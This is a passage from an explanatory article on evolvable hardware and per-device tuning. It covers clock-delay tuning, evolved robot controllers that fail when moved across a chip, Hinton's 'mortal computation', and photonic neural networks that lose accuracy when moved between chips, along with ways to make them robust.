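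The group also tuned the timing of ordinary digital chips. Suppose data passes through three stages that need 800, 1,000 and 600 picoseconds. If the clock signal reaches every register at the same time, the clock can tick only every 1,000 picoseconds, because the slowest stage needs that long. Delaying the signal to the register after the second stage by 200 picoseconds lets the clock tick every 800. The second stage still gets its 1,000 picoseconds, and the third gets the 600 it needs. The best delays differ between chips, so the algorithm searched for them on each one. Clock speeds rose by up to 25 per cent, and the method required 4 per cent more chip area and about a second of tuning.

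Evolution can also tune a device better than people do. In *Application of Evolvable Hardware Technique for a Microwave Circuit*, Kasai, Sakanashi and colleagues (2002) used a genetic algorithm to adjust a mixer, a radio component that has to suppress an unwanted copy of the signal. The mixer then suppressed the copy by a factor of 9.3 million, compared with 320,000 after engineers adjusted it.

In all of these cases, people designed the circuit and evolution set only a few adjustable values, which is why the search was so short. Factory tuning corrects permanent differences between chips. It can't adjust for a cold day or an ageing battery, so the circuit design still has to tolerate those.

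### Robot controllers on half a chip

In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues evolved circuits on a different array, with 256 programmable transistors, to steer a small wheeled robot. During evolution, a simulated robot sent its sensor readings to the real chip, and the chip's outputs drove the simulated motors. The robot first had to avoid obstacles, then use a camera to find a coloured target in an empty arena, and finally find the target in a maze of cylinders.

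All ten runs succeeded at every stage, which is better evidence of repeatability than a single run. They took an average of about 260 generations to learn to avoid obstacles, another 1,230 to find the target and another 5,590 to find it in the maze. The researchers also tested one controller from each stage ten times on the real robot, where it earned between 93 and 96 per cent of its simulated score.

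Each candidate usually had six trials with different starting positions. Its worst trial counted six times as much as its best, a compromise between average and worst-case scoring. This selected for controllers that could cope with noisy sensors and varied surroundings, but the trials did not vary the chip.

The researchers evolved ten obstacle-avoiding controllers on the top half of the chip, but all ten failed when moved to the bottom half. One that had driven laps of the arena now spun on the spot. The researchers then repeated the experiment, randomly assigning each trial to one half of the chip, and all ten runs produced controllers that worked on both halves.

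These circuits depended on their location much more than the tone discriminator, which lost only about 7 per cent of its score when Thompson moved it. But evolving them to work in both halves of the chip didn't take much longer. The run that Garvie and colleagues describe in detail took about 500 generations with both halves, compared with 300 for the top half alone. They had only one chip and used both halves in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the controllers would work on another chip.

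The team also found that earlier tests on a physical device can affect a candidate's score. Some circuits that had been evolved to recognise spoken words did better the more often they were tested, probably because electric charge built up on the chip. When a new candidate drained the charge, the scores of the whole population dropped. Loading random configurations between tests solved the problem. A device that evolves in use needs a similar precaution, or it may select circuits that work only after a particular series of other circuits has run.

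### Neural networks that die with their hardware

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023), a pioneer of neural networks, proposes designing computers to depend on their individual hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but any of them can run the same program. A computer that learns what to do could give up that ability and use very low-power analogue hardware. Its learning algorithm would use the hardware's peculiarities without an accurate model of them. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the learned knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Thompson's algorithm had used his chip's stray physical effects in much the same way, without any model of them.

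Photonic neural networks, which calculate with light, have the same difficulty. Analogue settings such as heating currents determine the strengths of their connections, and small disturbances change the results. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) mention that one of their earlier networks fell from 99 to 67 per cent accuracy at recognising handwritten digits when the temperature shifted by 0.2 °C.

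One way to deal with a chip's imperfections is to train the network on the chip itself. The later version of the same work, *Physical neural networks using sharpness-aware training* (2026), reports that in simulation, networks trained this way did even worse on other devices than networks trained on an idealised model. The researchers therefore look for settings that still work well when changed slightly. At each step, their algorithm finds the small change in the settings that would increase the error most, then adjusts the settings to reduce the error at that point. They report that the trained settings can be moved between devices without losing accuracy.

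### What tuning to one chip costs on another

Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, worked out why tuning to one chip harms performance on others. As a simple case, suppose some property of each chip differs from the design by a random amount *d*, with mean zero and mean square *σ*<sup>2</sup>. A setting *c* can correct for this difference, leaving an error of (*d* + *c*)<sup>2</sup>.

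No correction: average error = *σ*<sup>2</sup>

Tuned to chip A (*c* = −*d*<sub>A</sub>), used on chip A: error = 0

Tuned to chip A, used on chip B: average error of (*d*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)<sup>2</sup> = 2*σ*<sup>2</sup>

Tuning removes an error of *σ*<sup>2</sup> on chip A and adds the same amount on chip B, because B now has A's correction as well as its own deviation. Bashir and colleagues show that the same holds when tuning can remove only part of the error, as long as the deviations are small. Their simulations of complete networks closely matched this prediction at moderate variation, but at the largest variation they tried, the gap between the two chips was 28 per cent smaller than predicted.

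They compared this with a form of domain randomisation that draws new simulated chips at every training step. One task was to tell genuine banknotes from forgeries. When the chips varied most, networks tuned to one chip were at least 99.9 per cent accurate on it but 67.9 per cent accurate on unseen chips. Networks trained on varied chips were 93.7 per cent accurate on unseen chips. When the chips varied little, both methods exceeded 99.5 per cent on unseen chips, so the choice between them made little difference.

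The advantage of varied training depends on knowing how real chips vary. It shrank when the researchers trained with the wrong assumptions about which errors occur together.

### When is local adaptation worthwhile?

Local adaptation works only if conditions stay the same for much longer than the device takes to adapt. A circuit that takes 20 seconds to recover and needs to do so once an hour is out of action about 0.6 per cent of the time. If it has to recover every minute, it is out of action a third of the time. The tone discriminator would take far longer to adapt, because testing 50 circuits for five seconds each over 100 generations takes about seven hours. A room can warm up and cool down again in that time.

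The device also has to be able to fail safely while it adapts. Most new candidates are worse than the current design, and some don't work at all. A radio filter can process test signals during a pause, but an aircraft can't try out bad controllers in flight. A spare chip would help, since one could keep working while the other evolved. Garvie and colleagues' set-up suggests connecting the real chip to a simulated robot instead, so that a bad candidate crashes only in simulation. In either case, the equipment that scores candidates has to be reliable and has to survive the conditions that disabled the circuit.

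Adapting each unit also takes time. At three seconds per chip, tuning a million phone filters takes one testing machine about 35 days. At seven hours per chip, it would take nearly 800 years. Evolving a general design on several chips takes more work at the start, but the manufacturer does it only once. The manufacturer can also test that design thoroughly and rely on the results for every copy. If each chip evolves its own circuit, every circuit has to be tested separately at every temperature. Factory tuning mostly avoids this extra testing, because all the chips share a structure that engineers understand.

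Having to train each device separately is also the main practical objection to mortal computation, because a large neural network is expensive to train even once. The owner of a thousand mortal machines would have to train each of them, whereas copying a digital network takes seconds. According to Hinton, an old machine can pass its knowledge on to a new one, but the new one still has to learn it.

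These drawbacks must be weighed against the performance that a general design gives up. In the banknote task, the general design lost about 6 percentage points at the largest variation between chips and almost nothing when the chips were similar. The phone filters gained much more from individual tuning, because none of them would have worked without it. A general design therefore loses little performance when the differences between devices are small compared with the error the task can tolerate, but loses a lot or fails entirely when they are large.

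### Sensing the conditions and adjusting

An engineer can use different strategies for different conditions. A device can be tuned once in the factory and still adjust to changes in temperature and supply voltage during use.

One way to adjust is to evolve several circuits in advance, each for a small part of the temperature range, so that together they cover all of it. NASA Tech Briefs described this plan in April 2004. Keymeulen and colleagues proposed storing such circuits in a spacecraft's memory before launch and switching between them as the temperature changes. Switching is much faster than evolving a new circuit and doesn't require trying untested ones. If each circuit worked over a 10 °C range, as the tone discriminator did, covering 0 to 40 °C would take at least four. But the plan covers only conditions that someone has foreseen and the device can measure, and a thermometer can't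 detect a broken transistor. Further evolution could remain an option for other conditions.

A single design can also use sensor readings to change its behaviour, as the pole-balancing controllers could. This requires no switching, but evolution has to find a design that uses the readings well.

Gao and Zheng (2026), in *LCAP*, combined a general design with a quick adjustment for each chip. They simulated photonic networks that recognise handwritten digits, and first found one correction that worked well on average across 80 chips. They then tuned 40 of those chips individually and looked for patterns in the extra corrections. To set up a new chip without training it individually, their method sends 32 fixed test signals through it and uses the outputs to estimate which extra correction it needs.

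| Method | Average accuracy on 30 new chips | Accuracy on the worst chip |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| One shared correction | 92.7% | 89.2% |
| Shared correction plus 32 test signals | 93.4% | 90.5% |

The shared correction provided nearly all the improvement. The individual adjustment helped 27 of the 30 chips, but the average gain was small. The balance might differ on real hardware, because Gao and Zheng gave every simulated chip some of the same errors, which a shared correction can remove. They also don't report how accurate the 30 chips would have been after full individual tuning, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the 32 test signals provided.
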